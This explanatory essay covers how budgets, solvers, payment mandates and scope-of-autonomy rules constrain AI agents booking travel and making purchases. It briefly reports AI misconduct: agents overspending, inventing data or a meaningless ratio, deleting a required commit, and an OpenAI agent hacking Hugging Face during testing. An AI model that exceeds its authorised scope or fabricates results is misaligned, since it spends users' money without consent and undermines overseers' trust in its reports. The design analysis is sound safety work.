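An excellent answer that costs one credit too much therefore earns nothing.

When the agent proposes a call, INTENT holds it back and simulates the rest of the run. A small language model, trained on logs of real tool calls, generates a plausible result for each call. The agent responds to these results as if they were real until it gives a final answer. Every simulated call succeeds, so the simulation shows which calls the agent plans to make if no call fails.

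A second small model then estimates the chance $\rho_k$ that call $k$ will give the agent what it wants. INTENT assumes that the agent will repeat a failed call until it works, with the same chance each time. The expected number of attempts is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,(1-\rho_k)^{n-1}\rho_k = \frac{1}{\rho_k},$$

so a call with price $c_k$ counts as $c_k/\rho_k$. If $B_t$ is the money left, INTENT lets the proposed call run when

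$$c_t \le B_t \quad \text{and} \quad \gamma \sum_{k \ge t} \frac{c_k}{\rho_k} \le B_t.$$

The risk factor $\gamma$ makes the check stricter when it is high and more lenient when it is low.

Suppose the agent plans a data call that uses 4 credits and has a chance of 0.8, followed by a search that uses 1 credit and has a chance of 0.25. The data call counts as 5 credits and the search as 4, for a total of 9. With 10 credits left, the plan passes at a risk factor of 1 but fails at 1.2, which raises the total to 10.8.

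If a plan fails, INTENT gives the agent the list of simulated calls with their prices and chances, and the agent has to plan again. INTENT leaves out the simulated results so that the agent can't copy them into its answer.

In one test, a user wanted Google's quarterly cash flow, balance sheet, income statement and financial ratios for at most 50 credits. Without INTENT, an agent that knew the prices spent 38 credits on the cash flow, noted that it had 12 left, and bought the balance sheet for 23 anyway. With INTENT, the agent first proposed the same 38-credit call. INTENT rejected it because, with an estimated 35% chance of success, the call counted as about 109 credits. INTENT also rejected the agent's second proposal, a 7-credit tool with a 2% chance of success. It accepted the third, at 9 credits, and the agent finished the task for 43.

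### How much the forecast adds

Liu, Tian and colleagues tested INTENT on 765 tasks from StableToolBench, in which agents answer questions by calling online services. They gave the agent 50 credits per task and a choice of 20 tools, and set each tool's price at random between 5 and 50 credits. A task counted as solved only if the agent stayed within the budget and a language model judged the answer successful.

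| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-4.1 mini: over budget | GPT-5 nano: solved | GPT-5 nano: over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prices shown | 19.1% | 65.5% | 18.1% | 75.3% |
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 30.9% | 32.8% | 48.5% | 12.4% |
| DFSDT | 44.9% | 0% | 57.2% | 0% |
| BTP | 46.4% | 0% | 57.7% | 0% |
| BATS | 53.0% | 0% | 52.8% | 0% |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 0% | 76.0% | 0% |

DFSDT explores alternative sequences of calls and drops any that would exceed the budget. BTP sets a call quota for each tool in advance. Here, BATS, the system built around Budget Tracker, had to use a single budget for all tools instead of one for each.

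Showing the agent the tool prices and its own spending helped, but GPT-4.1 mini still overspent in almost a third of the tasks. All the methods that enforced the budget prevented overspending. Of these, INTENT solved the most tasks with each model, but it used about three times as many tokens as prompting alone. The 50 credits cover only the tools, so the user would pay for those tokens separately.

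The simulation made a fairly small difference to this result. When Liu, Tian and colleagues removed it and checked only the next call, still dividing the price by the chance of success, GPT-4.1 mini solved 60.2% of tasks, compared with 63.8% for the full system. When they kept the simulation but assumed that every call would work, the model solved 59.3%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since switching off the reuse of earlier simulations, which exists mainly to save time, raised the rate to 65.3%.

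One likely reason is that the plans were short. Under INTENT, GPT-4.1 mini spent an average of 24.9 credits per task and 19.1 credits per call, which suggests that it usually made only one or two paid calls and had little left to simulate after the first. Looking ahead should matter more for a trip that needs several bookings, such as a train and a hotel, but a longer simulation also has more steps that can be wrong.

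### Where the estimate goes wrong

An expected cost below the budget doesn't mean that the agent will finish within it. In the example with 10 credits left, the agent can afford one data call and up to six searches, or two data calls and up to two searches. The chance that it finishes is

$$0.8\,(1-0.75^6) + 0.16\,(1-0.75^2) \approx 0.73,$$

so about one run in four would fail even if both estimated chances were exactly right.

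The experiments used a risk factor of 0.5, which lets a plan through even if its estimated cost is twice the money left. In the same example, the plan would pass with only 5 credits, although it would then have just a 20% chance of success, because both calls would have to work at the first attempt. Allowing such a plan can make sense when the reward for stopping without an answer is zero anyway. Liu, Tian and colleagues found that the share of solved tasks fell gradually as they raised the factor, and so did the average cost. The forecast therefore only guides the agent, and the first half of the rule, an ordinary ceiling, keeps it within the budget.

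The assumption about retries is harder to defend. Liu, Tian and colleagues treat $c_k/\rho_k$ as a pessimistic estimate, because an agent can learn from a failed attempt and do better next time. But the chance of success can also fall after a failure. Suppose a database covers a quarter of all companies. The first call for a random company succeeds with a chance of 0.25, so the formula implies an average of four attempts. If the company is missing, however, every attempt will fail, and an agent that keeps trying will use up its whole budget. The estimate is then far too optimistic, and it is most wrong when the agent is stuck in a loop.

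INTENT also allows a call it has just rejected if the agent proposes it again and the call fits the remaining budget, on the assumption that the agent must need it. Repetition may indicate need in some agents, but the Qwen3-8B agent with the duplicate blocker also kept proposing calls it had already made and gained nothing from them.

INTENT's simulation ends when the agent gives an answer, and INTENT assumes that the agent has enough information by then. This assumption fails in an example that the paper presents as a success, in which a user asked for Google's current ratio (current assets divided by current liabilities). The agent never obtained the current liabilities. Instead, it subtracted shareholders' equity from total liabilities, a calculation with no financial meaning, and reported a ratio of 0.73, which it said could point to tighter short-term liquidity. INTENT estimates the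 cost of what the agent intends to do, so a plan to stop too soon is cheap and easily passes the check.

The random prices may also make the method look more effective than it is. In StableToolBench, price and quality were unrelated, so the agent could switch to a cheaper tool without any general loss of quality. With real services, a cheaper tool is often cheaper because its quality is lower.

### Critics and solvers

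INTENT checks only cost. A trip plan has to meet many more conditions, and one that meets most of them can still be useless. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this, with 1,225 requests for trips of three to seven days. Each request sets a budget, and harder ones add wishes such as a type of room, a cuisine or no flights. The plan must also meet eight commonsense conditions that the user never mentions, such as a sensible route between cities and the minimum stay at each place. The agent had 30 steps to search for options and produce a plan.

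GPT-4 met all the conditions in 0.6% of its plans, and the other models in none. Looking at the conditions one by one gives a better impression. In the baseline that *Formal-LLM* (2024) reports, GPT-4 met 63.3% of the commonsense conditions, but only 2.0% of its plans met all of them. If a plan has to meet eight independent conditions with a chance of 63.3% each, it succeeds with a chance of

$$0.633^8 \approx 0.026,$$

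which is close to what happened. Even with a chance of 95% for each condition, one plan in three would fail.

One remedy is to check the finished plan and return it to the model with a list of errors. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes a system in which a language model proposes a plan and small programs called critics each test it against one condition, such as whether the total cost is within the budget. The model receives any errors and tries again. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) describes a version for TravelPlanner that stops when all critics accept the plan or after ten rounds. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) reports a success rate of 15%, compared with 2.2% for step-by-step reasoning without critics.

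Another approach leaves the planning to a solver, a program that takes a set of conditions as formulas and looks for values that satisfy all of them. For the trip above, with $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{hotel}}$ as the prices of the ticket and of one night, one formula would be

$$p_{\text{train}} + 3\,p_{\text{hotel}} \le 600.$$

The solver chooses the train and the hotel together, so it wouldn't pick the £220 ticket if the rest of the budget couldn't cover a suitable hotel. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024), a language model translates the request into steps and code that call such a solver. *CARL* (2026) still describes this method as the state of the art on TravelPlanner and gives the figures in the last two rows below.

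| What constrains the plan | Model | Plans that met every condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | GPT-4 | 0.6% |
| Written rules for the order of steps | GPT-4 | 9.2% |
| Critics, up to ten rounds | Not stated here | 15% |
| Solver | Mistral-Large | 66.7% |
| Solver | GPT-4 | 93.3% |

The rows come from different versions of the test, so only large differences between them mean much. Some versions give the model all the relevant travel information in its prompt, while others require it to search. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the first row doesn't show what current models can do without help.

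With the same solver, GPT-4 scored 26.6 points higher than Mistral-Large. The solver applies the same rules to both, so the difference probably comes from how well each model turned the request into code. If a model leaves "no flights" out of the code, the solver may return a plan with a flight, and that plan will satisfy every condition the solver received.

*State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) checks conditions while the agent builds the plan. The plan can't move forward until the system has certified the relevant condition, which catches an error before other steps depend on it. A total budget is harder to check this way, because a train ticket may fit the budget until a hotel is added to the plan.

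### When no plan fits

Sometimes no plan satisfies all the conditions. A solver can prove this for the options it has been given, but a system of critics can't, because ten rejected plans may mean that the task is impossible or just that the model hasn't found one that works.

Many solvers can also return a group of conflicting conditions. Suppose the user wants a quiet hotel for at most £150 a night, within ten minutes of the meeting. The only quiet hotel in town costs £190, and it is also the only hotel that close to the meeting. The solver might report that the price and the distance conflict. If the user accepts a longer journey, there is still no solution, because the price also conflicts with the wish for quiet. It would be better for the agent to tell the user that raising the limit to £190 resolves both conflicts.

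*Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) describes solver-based systems that revise the request in this way over several rounds. The user has to make or at least approve the revisions, because a limit that the agent can raise isn't a hard limit.

A solver's proof that no option works applies only to the data it was given. If the search tool returned twelve hotels, the solver has shown that none of those twelve fits, but another hotel might. One more search could be worthwhile before the agent reports failure, provided the harness limits how often the agent can search again.

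Common tests give agents little reason to report that a task is impossible. Xie, Zhang and colleagues paid graduate students to write a valid plan for every request, so TravelPlanner contains no impossible requests. When a city had no transport or attractions in the database, agents typically invented some or gave no answer. In the test of INTENT, an extensive search found no affordable solution for about 18% of the tasks. An honest answer of "not possible for 50 credits" presumably scored no higher on these tasks than a poor answer.

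A plan can also become impossible after the user has accepted it, for instance when the hotel cancels the room. A solver can then replan the whole trip, but *Replan, Repair, or Edit* (2026) points out that in one such system, full replanning doesn't try to stay close to the old plan. The new plan may use a different train even though the user has already bought a ticket for the original one. The harness can prevent this by adding everything the user has paid for as a fixed condition.

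### Limits on the shape of a run

A developer can also restrict which steps may follow which, without estimating the resources they will use. In a fixed workflow, the program sets the order. For example, a booking program might search for hotels, compare them, show the user a proposal and book the room, calling a model within each stage. A workflow with no way back to an earlier stage can't loop between stages, although the agent can still get stuck within one.

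Fixing a plan in advance makes an agent less flexible. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) argues that nobody can set a fixed path for open-ended research, because each discovery changes what to look at next. Booking a hotel is more predictable. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agent search freely and fix only the order of the last steps, where mistakes are expensive.

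The harness can permit different tools at each stage. If it offers the booking tool only after a proposal has passed its checks, the agent can't book a room while it is still comparing options, even if it forgets its instructions. But the developer has to foresee which tools each stage needs. An agent without a map tool in the comparison stage may well guess the journey times.

Replanning needs a limit of its own. INTENT shows why, because its published pseudocode runs as long as the remaining budget isn't negative, and a rejected call costs nothing:

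```
while budget >= 0:
    the agent proposes a call, or answers and stops
    if INTENT accepts the call:
        run it and subtract its price from the budget
    else:
        show the agent why, and let it plan again
```

INTENT accepts a rejected call if the agent immediately repeats it, but it stores only the latest rejection. An agent that alternates between two rejected calls therefore never spends a credit, and the budget never ends the run. INTENT also removes tools with a very low estimated chance of success, which would end some of these cycles but not all. A mechanism designed to save money thus creates an unbounded path of the type Hou and colleagues searched for. The limit of ten rounds prevents the same problem with the critics.

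Sub-agents can multiply costs faster than anything else in a run. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started 50 of them for a simple question. Anthropic found that agents were poor at judging how much effort a task deserved, so its engineers wrote rules into the lead agent's prompt:

| Task | Sub-agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | None; one agent works alone | 3–10 |
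| Direct comparison | 2–4 | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 | No number given |

Under these rules, sub-agents make at most 60 calls for a comparison. Fifty sub-agents making only three calls each would make 150 calls for a question that should take no more than ten.

Anthropic reports that the rules helped prevent overinvestment in simple questions, but gives no figures from before and after. Like a visible budget, the rules don't enforce anything, but a harness could check the same numbers before it starts any sub-agents:

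```
before starting new sub-agents:
    if the agent asking is itself a sub-agent:            refuse
    if running + new > 10:                                refuse
    if calls reserved + calls for the new ones > 150:     refuse
```

The first line matters most because nested limits multiply. If a lead agent may start ten sub-agents and each of those may start ten more, one request can result in 111 agents, including the lead.

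Checking a plan before it starts makes sense because correcting it afterwards is difficult. In the system Anthropic described, the lead agent waited for each group of sub-agents to finish and couldn't redirect them in the meantime, so an unclear assignment wasted the whole group's work. In one case, a sub-agent researched the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. A limit of three sub-agents would not have prevented this. Anthropic reported that it helped to give each sub-agent a specific goal, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

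A strict limit can reduce accuracy. On Anthropic's own test of research tasks, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone. Systems with several agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for a single agent. Anthropic attributes much of the benefit to this extra token use, so a limit that cuts most of the tokens probably reduces the improvement too.

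### Spending mandates

All the checks described so far run on the agent's side. When the agent buys something, the seller and the payment provider can also check the purchase. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025 and has since handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards.

As AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains, a user who won't be present for the purchase signs two open mandates in advance. A mandate is a digital document with a signature that reveals any later change. The checkout mandate lists what the agent may buy and from whom, and the payment mandate limits how the agent may pay. A purchase then takes these steps:

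1. The agent puts together an order, and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent signs closed mandates for this exact order and presents them together with the open ones.
3. The credential provider, which supplies the card or other means of payment, checks the payment against the user's conditions.
4. The merchant checks the order against the conditions in the checkout mandate and takes the payment.

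AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in deterministic code, even if the merchant uses a language model for other work. If the agent chose a £700 hotel when the limit was £600, the check would fail regardless of any argument in the agent's messages. A merchant or credential provider that can't determine whether a condition is met can return an error that brings the user back to approve the order themselves.

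The conditions on items are precise enough to allow either of two alternatives but not both. In one example, the user wants a pair of socks and a pair of shoes in either of two styles. An order with the socks and one of the styles passes, while an order with both pairs of shoes fails. A user could list two acceptable hotel rooms in the same way, and the agent could book either but not both in one order.

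The conditions on money need more care. An amount range applies to each payment, while a budget applies to the running total of repeated payments. If a user allows monthly payments of up to $100 for a year, the agent can spend $1,200. A budget of $500 would stop it after five full payments. The units may also differ. The amount range is in cents, so 20000 means $200, but AP2's example budget is 1000.00, which appears to be in dollars. Someone who enters 20000 for both may have allowed the agent to spend $20,000 in total.

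To prevent an agent from using one mandate for several orders, AP2 forbids it to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the last one. This rule works only if the agent cooperates, but AP2 treats agents as potential attackers, so a cautious payment provider would keep its own record of the mandates it has accepted. AP2 also recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and the mandates in its published examples last one hour.

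AP2 doesn't yet cover cases where an agent passes its mandate to another agent. In a system with sub-agents, the simplest arrangement is for the sub-agents to search and the main agent, which holds the mandate, to make every purchase.

The agent also drafts the mandates that the user signs. A separate program, which must not rely on a language model, displays the draft and collects the signature. If the draft permits any hotel in town for up to £600, the room above the bar meets its conditions, and every later check will confirm that the user agreed to the booking.

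### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A checker enforces only the rules someone has written down. *Formal-LLM*, for example, used formal rules to specify the permitted order of steps, and all the plans it generated followed them. But only 9.2% of those plans passed TravelPlanner's own evaluation, because the rules covered only part of what a good plan requires.

TravelPlanner's conditions also have gaps. *CRAFT* (2026) notes that such tests take travel times from a table, so a system can get a perfect score without working out a route. A plan that breaks no rules may still be poor. In *TripTailor* (2025), GPT-4o produced a feasible and sensible plan for 21.5% of requests, but only about 7.5% of its plans were as good as real itineraries. GPT-4o is now an old model, but such a gap doesn't depend on the model alone, because feasibility and quality are different measures.

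Some wishes are hard to write as conditions. *TripScore* (2025) observes that solvers handle rigid rules well but vague intentions badly. A program can check a price, but to check whether a hotel is quiet it needs a proxy, such as the share of reviews that complain about noise. A language model can read the reviews and judge the noise directly. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026) notes that critics can be programs, language models or even people. But a language-model critic can make the same mistake about a hotel as the agent it is checking, particularly if both run on the same model.

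Writing the conditions also takes work. *ItinBench* (2026) found that conventional planning algorithms solved its tasks almost perfectly, but only after extensive preparation and with code written for those tasks. *VeriPlan* (2025) points out that many verification tools expect users to understand formal languages, so most people who want to book a hotel couldn't use them. Language models can do some of this work. In the LLM-Modulo work, they successfully wrote the critics for the explicit conditions and for several of the commonsense ones. Someone should still test the critics on plans with known faults, because an error in a critic affects every plan it examines.

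A written condition can also be one that the user doesn't want. TravelPlanner rejects any trip that includes the same restaurant twice. Most tourists probably want that variety, but someone who finds a good noodle bar on the first evening may want to go back. The checker would then reject the plan they would like best, and the agent would have to ask the user to find out about this preference.

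## Agreeing the scope of a task with the user

A checker can enforce a limit of £200 a night on a booking, but it can't account for unstated preferences, such as the user being happy to pay £190 for a good night's sleep. The agent has to ask about these, or make a sensible guess and let the user correct it. Developers therefore also describe how the model should behave when a request leaves something open, and train it to behave that way.

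The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave, allows an agent to act on its own only within a scope of autonomy that it shares with the user (OpenAI, 2025). The scope defines which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (including time, money and access to data), and when the agent must pause for clarification or approval.

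The limit on sub-goals rules out unrequested actions, even well-meant ones. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model helping a user through a difficult situation with a colleague may suggest what to say but must not message the colleague itself. Similarly, an agent booking a hotel that notices rooms are cheaper a day later could tell the user, but it shouldn't email the organiser to move the meeting.

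### The London trip

OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who wants a business trip to London for 15–18 March, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, flights from San Francisco and ground transport. The user tells the agent to book everything through a saved travel account. The agent first proposes a scope. It will look for flights that arrive on the 15th and return on the 18th, assume that the user prefers non-stop, and reserve a hotel for three nights. It will spend no more than $4,000 in total and finish booking within 24 hours. It then asks for corrections and for permission to start.

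The proposal settles a potentially expensive ambiguity. "March 15–18" might mean the days in London or the days away from home, and a flight that lands on the 15th would normally leave San Francisco on the 14th. A user who can't leave until the 15th can object before the agent buys a ticket.

The user never mentioned a budget, so the $4,000 is the agent's own figure. Correcting a figure is easier than thinking of one, but a user who replies "yes" without much thought has authorised $4,000 of spending, even if $2,500 would have been enough.

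The proposal also gives no criterion for choosing a hotel other than location. An agent could follow every line and still book a noisy room above a bar in Canary Wharf. OpenAI advises that a good scope resolves the most consequential uncertainties about the user's goals and values, so a line about noise might be worth adding for someone with meetings the next morning.

An agent doesn't need to discuss the scope with the user when the product already sets it. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who has selected an option to apply code changes automatically asks for a repair. The agent edits the code without asking for permission again.

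### A record of the agreement

OpenAI recommends recording the scope in a semi-structured format, so that the platform can validate, enforce and audit it. It suggests a record called `ScopeOfAutonomy` with five fields. For the hotel request, the record might look like this:

```
ScopeOfAutonomy
  allowed_tools:       search_hotels, read_reviews, book_room
  latest_time:         18:00 today
  max_cost:            £600
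  tool_constraints:    book_room: one booking, three nights,
                       at most £200 a night
  additional_details:  Quiet and closeness matter most. Any price
                       up to £200 is equally good.
```

The harness can enforce the first four fields with checks like those described earlier. The last field, which contains the user's actual criterion, is free text that only a model can interpret. So the record makes overspending easier to prevent than over-optimisation. Writing the criterion down still helps, because the harness can show it to the model again just before the booking, even if context compression has removed the original request.

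The name `max_cost` does not make clear which cost it limits. OpenAI counts even generating tokens as a side effect, because it can use the user's time and money. The record therefore needs a separate limit for the cost of running the agent.

Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When it expires, the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. A long timer does little to limit loops, since a stuck agent that spends 15 cents every ten seconds could spend about $1,300 in 24 hours. The timer is more useful for ending old permissions. Someone who approved a hotel booking in March probably doesn't want the agent to act on that approval when a room becomes free in June.

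The timer could also run out after the agent has bought the flights but before it has found a hotel. OpenAI tells the model to prepare for sudden shutdowns before taking irreversible steps, for example by doing a dry run or documenting how to reverse what it has done. For the London trip, the agent could check that a suitable hotel is available before buying the flights, and reserve the hotel first if cancellation is free.

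OpenAI lists starting sub-agents as a high-risk activity, alongside hacking and deception, and prohibits it unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise it. Sub-agents must work under the same scope and obey later changes, including a request to stop. They must also share one allowance, as with the quotas discussed earlier, instead of each receiving a full copy.

The strictest part of the rule forbids the agent from leaving the agreed scope, even when leaving it seems best for the user. If the only quiet hotel costs £205 a night, the agent has to ask for approval, and the room may be gone before the user replies. A user who foresees this can give conditional permission, such as "up to £220 if nothing quiet is available for £200".

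The agent must also ask the user when a broader scope would substantially improve the result. Slight improvements don't justify interrupting the user. In a hotel search, for example, there is almost always a slightly better hotel at a slightly higher price, and reporting each one would be tiresome. It would be better to present one comparison at the end of the search.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

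OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the London example still has a $4,000 cap and a 24-hour limit, which the model may not exceed even to benefit the user.

In 2025, the rule on side effects applied at root level, so neither users nor developers could override it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs. Users can override it, but only explicitly, for example by telling the agent to delete old emails permanently instead of archiving them.

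Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets this change, but also relays an assessment from Anthropic's Opus model that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. The instruction to treat side effects as real, even if the task looks like a test, remains at root level. Mowshowitz also notes a new instruction not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. An agent without permission to book a room therefore can't have a sub-agent book it.

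### A fixed scope or good judgement

Anthropic, by contrast, generally favours good judgement over strict rules, while keeping a small number of absolute prohibitions. It takes this approach in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models.

The best argument for judgement is that rules often fail to anticipate every situation. Suppose the record permits any quiet hotel near the meeting, and a recent reviewer mentions that builders have started work next door. The record has no rule about building work, but an agent that understands why the user wants quiet will look elsewhere. Anthropic compares relying on an agent's judgement with trusting experienced senior professionals, who don't have to follow rigid checklists.

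Anthropic also argues that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn more generally to protect itself instead of meeting the person's needs. By the same reasoning, a model trained to request approval for every step might become worse at helping users in other ways. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding, which is a reason to be cautious about rules but doesn't prove that they backfire.

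The first argument for a fixed scope is that clear rules, as Anthropic acknowledges, are predictable, make violations easier to identify, and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. Anyone can check whether an agent spent more than £600, but two reasonable people might disagree about whether it chose a quiet enough hotel.

Clear rules also make a model harder to manipulate, which matters when an agent deals with sellers. Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting a product's description could raise its sales to AI buyers. If an agent booking a hotel may exceed its limit whenever it has a good reason, hotels have an incentive to give it such a reason.

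Anthropic recommends rules where errors would be severe, where individual judgement may not be robust, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Spending someone else's money meets the last condition, and a large non-refundable purchase may also meet the first. So even by Anthropic's criteria, it makes sense to fix the spending limit and let the agent use its judgement to choose among hotels within that limit.

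OpenAI has also moved some way towards relying on judgement. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz thinks the contrast between the two companies has, if anything, widened, because OpenAI still relies on rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character.

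For the scope of a task, however, the two approaches can work together. Clubic describes an example from the new version in which an agent may pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change from one month to the next, the agent must stop, even though the amount is within its limit. The scope sets the most the agent may do, and here its judgement leads it to do less. This is usually the safer arrangement, since an unnecessary pause tends to do less harm than an unauthorised payment.

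Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This may be true of the example in which a user tells the agent to get a $150 change fee waived by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The agent must not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. Few people would disagree. The £205 hotel is harder if the user is on a plane and only one room is left. A fixed scope rules out the booking, but some users would be annoyed to land without a hotel because of £15.

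### Whether agents keep to the scope

Both documents describe intended behaviour, and both companies acknowledge that their models may fall short of it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the update came amid growing scrutiny after an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. That was a serious case of an agent breaking rules to pursue an assigned goal, but a single incident doesn't show how often agents exceed their scope.

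GLM-5.2's deletion of a required commit and Granite 4 Small's invented records, both described earlier, are smaller-scale examples of the same fault, but neither shows how common the fault is in general.

Models may also ask too rarely because nobody has told them they can. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues found that models abstained more often when told they could, which supports this explanation. But asking for missing information was only one kind of abstention in their test, so the test doesn't directly measure how well models elicit preferences.

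A direct test would need a simulated user who reveals hidden preferences only when the agent asks. The test could score the value of the agent's final choice, minus a penalty for each question. This would be fairer than counting only the preferences uncovered, which would favour an agent that asked about everything, or only the questions asked, which would favour one that never asked. On the earlier 100-point scale, with 2 points deducted per question, an agent that chose a hotel worth 90 after twelve questions would score 66, while one that chose a hotel worth 82 after one question would score 80.

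Even this test would probably underestimate how much questions burden real users, because a simulated user can answer the twelfth question as carefully as the first. A test of overstepping could place a better option just outside the agreed scope and count how often the agent takes it without permission. It would also need tasks that the agent can complete within the scope, to identify agents that stop for no good reason.

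### Which uncertainties deserve a question

Under OpenAI's 2025 version, the model should assume that users have roughly the preferences of an average, reasonable person, and it should avoid trivial questions. But when the user's goals are unclear and the model can act in the world, it should minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

A simple calculation combines the two. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, $L$ the loss to the user if it is, and $q$ the cost of interrupting the user. If the user knows the answer, a question is worth asking when

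$$pL > q.$$

Suppose an interruption costs the user the equivalent of £3. If two suitable rooms differ only in whether they include breakfast, the agent might have a 50% chance of guessing wrong, at a loss of £4. The expected loss is £2, so it should guess. If the only available room is non-refundable at £555, and there is a 10% chance that it will go to waste because the user's dates aren't final, the expected loss is £55.50, so the agent should ask whether the dates are final. If it can get the same room at the same price with free cancellation, the loss $L$ falls to almost nothing and the agent doesn't need to ask.

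OpenAI uses reversibility similarly in an example about a full inbox. The user asks the agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The agent suggests archiving the emails instead, so that the user can recover them. It also offers to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing, because that step is harder to undo.

A question is also worthless if no answer would change what the agent does. With hotels A, B and C from the earlier table, the agent doesn't need to know whether the user cares more about quiet or about a short journey, because A is best on both. But suppose A and C are full and the search finds hotel D, which is quiet but 35 minutes away. B is 15 minutes away and on a main road. Their values to two kinds of user might be:

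| User's priority | Chance | Hotel B | Hotel D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 60% | 40 | 80 |
| Short journey | 40% | 80 | 50 |

Without asking, the agent does best to book D, which has an expected value of $0.6 \times 80 + 0.4 \times 50 = 68$. If it asks, it can book the right hotel for either user and get 80. The question is therefore worth 12 points, well above a cost of 2. In general, if $\theta$ is the unknown preference and $U(a,\theta)$ the value of action $a$, the gain from a truthful answer is

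$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max_a U(a,\theta)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[U(a,\theta)\big].$$

The agent discovers this conflict only by searching, so a question at the start might have been unnecessary. But the user may no longer be available by the time the agent finds out. The agent can therefore state a conditional assumption in its first message, such as "If I can't find a hotel that is both quiet and close, I'll choose the quiet one". The user can correct it then, and the agent can later continue without asking.

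### Using what the agent already knows

An agent with a memory of earlier conversations can sometimes fill in a missing detail without asking. In an example from the 2026 version that Infobae describes, a model comparing job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours. It has to state this assumption so that the person can correct it.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that the model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. If something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask the user. Inferred preferences may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level.

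These rules could prevent some cases of optimising the wrong criterion. For example, if the user booked the cheapest hostel for a holiday last year, an agent might infer a general preference for low prices and rank this year's business hotels by price without asking. The user's request for quiet should take priority over that inference. If the agent still plans to use price to choose between two equally quiet and close hotels, it can say so in its proposal.

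Even an explicit standing instruction may not apply to every case. Clubic describes a user who has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should ask once and place the order if the user confirms. If the user orders cupcakes for their child's class, the model shouldn't ask at all, because the user clearly didn't mean the instruction to cover them.

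### When approval becomes automatic

Asking users for confirmation too often can make their approval meaningless. OpenAI warns in its 2025 version that a very narrow scope, with several confirmations for trivial actions, could get users into the habit of approving every request automatically. This is a concern rather than an experimental result.

Suppose a run has 30 steps, one of which is a serious mistake, and the user reads only three requests for approval carefully. If the agent asks before every step and the mistake is equally likely to be anywhere, the user catches it in

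$$\frac{3}{30} = 10\%$$

of runs. If the agent asks about only three steps, and its selection includes the mistake in 60% of runs, the user catches it in 60%. Choosing the three steps at random would give 10% again. So under these assumptions, even a slight ability to pick out risky steps makes fewer questions safer. In practice, a user who has approved twenty harmless searches may not read even three requests carefully.

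The weakness of this approach is that the agent may not recognise its own mistake. If it has misread the request as "find the cheapest hotel", it may be confident and see nothing to ask about. The developer should therefore require approval in code for certain actions, such as payments above a set amount and permanent deletions, however confident the model is. The model can decide whether to ask about anything else.

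A request for approval should also include the details the user needs to check, as in "Book hotel C for £357? It is 50 minutes from your meeting, and the booking is non-refundable." The user can then spot a problem the agent has missed, which they couldn't do if the agent only asked "May I continue?" The harness should take the price and cancellation terms from the booking tool instead of relying on the model's summary, which may leave out the detail that would make the user refuse.

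When an agent asks too rarely, it works on wrong guesses for longer. The harm depends on what it does in the meantime. Twenty minutes of searching by the wrong criterion wastes time and tokens, but the user can still reject the result. For the hotel request, the agent could propose a scope at the start, then search without interruption unless it finds a conflict that the user needs to settle. It would ask for approval before making a non-refundable booking. If the user has already authorised the booking and cancellation is free, it can book the room and tell the user the cancellation deadline.
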